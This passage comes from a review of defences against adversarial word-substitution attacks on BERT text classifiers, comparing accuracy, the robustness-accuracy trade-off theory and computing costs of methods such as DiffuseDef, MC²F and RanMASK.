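The GPT-4o vote has the highest accuracy under attack, but it was never tested against an attacker that searched for word changes that fool it. RanMASK and MaskPure score about 30 points lower, in a much harder test.

The strength of the attack also limits how much accuracy a filter can recover. DISP recovered 12.2 of the 26.7 points the attack had removed, whereas Sample Shielding had 80.9 points to recover.

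Even rows with the same dataset and attack differ in their texts, trained models and limits on the attacker. Across the studies discussed so far, the accuracy of an undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler ranged from 5.6% to 20%.

### Defences that keep the whole text

A fair comparison tests every defence on the same texts and against the same attacks. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; published at the ACL conference in 2025) comes close. It tests ATINTER, which rewrites the input, alongside defences that pass on the full text unchanged.

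FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training. It repeatedly searches for small changes to the word embeddings that make the classifier do worse, then trains the classifier to give the right label despite them. DiffuseDef adds a further step inside the network. It makes ten copies of BERT's internal representation of a text, adds random noise to each, and uses a trained layer to remove noise from each copy in five steps. The classifier then labels the average of the ten.

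The table shows accuracy on unaltered text, followed by accuracy under attack by TextFooler, with BERT as the base model. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Defence | AG News | IMDB | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% / 10.2% | 93.3% / 7.7% | 90.8% / 21.5% |
| ATINTER | 94.2% / 68.0% | 94.3% / 25.0% | 90.4% / 43.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.0% / 54.7% | 94.3% / 44.2% | 90.3% / 45.6% |
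| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | 94.8% / 84.5% | 94.4% / 82.1% | 90.3% / 66.7% |

ATINTER beat adversarial training on short news items but did much worse on long film reviews. None of the three defences lost more than half a point of clean accuracy, so their break-even shares are all about 2% or less. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the base model, though. When Li and colleagues built DiffuseDef on a different robust model, RSMI, it lost 3.1 points on IMDB and 4.4 on QNLI.

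DiffuseDef's random noise raises the same doubt as random filters. Li and colleagues say that noisy scores make it harder for an attacker to find the important words. With one noisy copy instead of ten, accuracy under attack on AG News fell from 84.5% to 64.2%. This may be because averaging makes the classifier more robust, or because a single copy lets the attacker succeed by luck more often.

Attacks with access to the network's internals did more damage. SemAttack, which searches for harmful changes to the embeddings, reduced DiffuseDef's accuracy on IMDB to 28.2%. That is still better than the 3.4% for FreeLB++ alone, but DiffuseDef's 82.1% under TextFooler greatly overstates its worst-case accuracy.

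Wang and Lin found much less benefit from adversarial training. In their benchmark, the older FreeLB method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 only from 6.6% to 8.6%. Their best method, TTSO++, which makes the model's probabilities less extreme, raised accuracy under TextFooler by 9 to 48 points across four models and four datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 0.05 points on average and by 1.4 points at most. The highest break-even share among the sixteen combinations is about 3%.

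Dang and Ma (2025) claim to have ended the trade-off with MC²F, the newest of these defences, described in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* and presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. The system learns which sentence embeddings are typical of ordinary texts. If a new text's embedding looks too unlikely, the system moves it by the shortest path back to the region of ordinary ones. It leaves other texts unchanged, which should help to preserve clean accuracy.

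With BERT and TextFooler, MC²F gave these results:

| Dataset | Clean: before → after | Under attack: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.71% → 92.71% | 6.10% → 52.60% |
| AG News | 94.68% → 95.13% | 14.70% → 53.80% |
| Yelp | 95.19% → 95.26% | 5.20% → 54.00% |

The figures support the claim that MC²F loses no accuracy on unaltered text in these three datasets. But the trade-off it is supposed to break was already small, since the three rival defences in the same experiments never lost more than 1.8 points. About half of the attacked texts still fooled MC²F. Dang and Ma report no attack designed to keep an altered text's embedding within the ordinary region, where MC²F would leave it unchanged.

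Little can be concluded from comparing figures across papers. Dang and Ma measured FreeLB's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler at 29.4%, more than three times Wang and Lin's figure, although undefended BERT scored about 6% in both studies.

### Is some loss unavoidable?

Robust image classifiers lose much more accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points of clean accuracy, depending on the dataset and the attack. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Losses like these started a dispute over whether robust models must be less accurate.

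Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error covers inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error covers correct answers that an attack can change to wrong ones. For undefended BERT on IMDB, natural error was 8.7 points and boundary error was 90.3. Sample Shielding changed these to roughly 13.2 and 12.4 in the fixed test. The dispute is about whether a classifier can reduce boundary error without increasing natural error.

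In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which a classifier can't be both highly accurate on unaltered examples and robust to attack. Each example belongs to class A or B and has one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is right, say, 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Each weak clue only slightly favours the right class, but averaging enough of them gives over 99% accuracy. The attacker can shift every weak clue just enough to make it favour the wrong class.

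Consider an attacked example of class A whose strong clue is right. Its strong clue points to A and its weak clues now point to B. An unattacked example of class B with a wrong strong clue looks exactly the same, so a classifier must give both the same label. Answering B is right for the unattacked kind, which makes up 5% of ordinary examples. Answering A is right for the attacked kind, which makes up 95% of attacked ones. If δ is the error on ordinary examples, this gives

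accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore scores at most 19% under attack, however much data it trains on. One that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without an attack. Giving up four points of clean accuracy thus gains at least 76 points under attack, so the break-even share of attacked inputs is at most 5%.

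Using only the strong clue has the same effect as filtering the weak ones out of the input. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real images of handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier trained only on strongly informative features was robust, and adding weaker features raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. The analogy with text is imperfect because TextFooler can also replace the strongest clue.

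Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real data need not force a trade-off between the two. They assume that any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart and that an attacker can move an example by less than r. An attacked example is then within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right. In four image datasets, images with different labels were at least three times as far apart as the usual attack size, except for a few duplicates and badly labelled images.

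This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. Picking the nearest class requires knowing every possible member of each class, but a real system has only a sample. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the gap between their theory and practice.

The two results are compatible because the classes overlap in the task of Tsipras and colleagues and are well separated in the data of Yang and colleagues. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) also reports proofs that the trade-off is unavoidable in some regression and classification problems and absent when the data are well separated.

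Theorists still disagree about whether robustness must reduce ordinary accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) notes that one earlier impossibility result covers only linear classifiers, and attributes the conflict between robustness and accuracy to that restriction. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can leave a fixed loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, even with unlimited data. The proof applies to a simplified transformer and data from overlapping Gaussian distributions.

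How much accuracy a text classifier must give up for robustness depends on which changes the attacker may make. "The acting is superb" and "The acting is awful" differ by one word but have opposite labels, so no classifier can be accurate on both and also resist every one-word change. If the attacker may use only true synonyms, it may be impossible to turn one sentence into the other, and this conflict may not arise. TextFooler falls between these cases because readers would give some of its altered texts a different label. A classifier that keeps the original label on those texts will disagree with the readers.

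### What a defence costs to run

Some defences require a lot of computation to train, while others add computation for every text they classify. The table gives Li and colleagues' estimates of the computation needed to classify one 256-token text with a BERT-based system.

| System | Operations per text | Compared with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT or FreeLB++ | 46 billion | 1 |
| DiffuseDef, one noise-removal step | 96 billion | 2.1 |
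| DiffuseDef, five steps | 267 billion | 5.8 |
| RanMASK with ten copies | 459 billion | 10 |

FreeLB++ needs no extra computation once in use, but its training took 10.5 times as long as ordinary training. Li and colleagues list only 1.1 times for DiffuseDef, which presumably leaves out training the FreeLB++ model it builds on. Wang and Lin measured 1.1 times for TTSO++ on SST-2, compared with 6.3 times for PGD, the slowest form of adversarial training in their benchmark.

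A filter that votes over k versions of a text needs k classifier passes. Sample Shielding uses 100 versions in its main test, each with only 30% of the words. If computation is proportional to length, that equals about 30 full passes, or 1.4 trillion operations. A RanMASK certificate based on 5,000 copies takes about 230 trillion operations.

A filter may instead call a language model once for each text. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses one to rewrite texts and reports that this improved classifiers' performance under attack by over 65%. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 4.9 trillion operations to read 256 tokens and write a 50-token summary, using the common rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token read or written. That is about as many as 106 BERT passes. The model is also likely to be slower than a voting filter, because it writes the summary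 one token at a time, whereas a server can run a voting filter's passes in parallel. The GPT-4o defence of Jiang and colleagues makes three such calls per text.

The break-even rule can include this cost. Let K be the extra running cost of 100 texts, measured in the number of errors that would do equal financial harm. The filter then pays when

q > (L + K) / (L + G)

If the extra computing for 100 reviews costs as much as one error, the break-even share for Sample Shielding in the fixed IMDB test rises from 5.8% to 7.1%. For a company that loses very little from a wrong label, that computing could easily cost more than one error.
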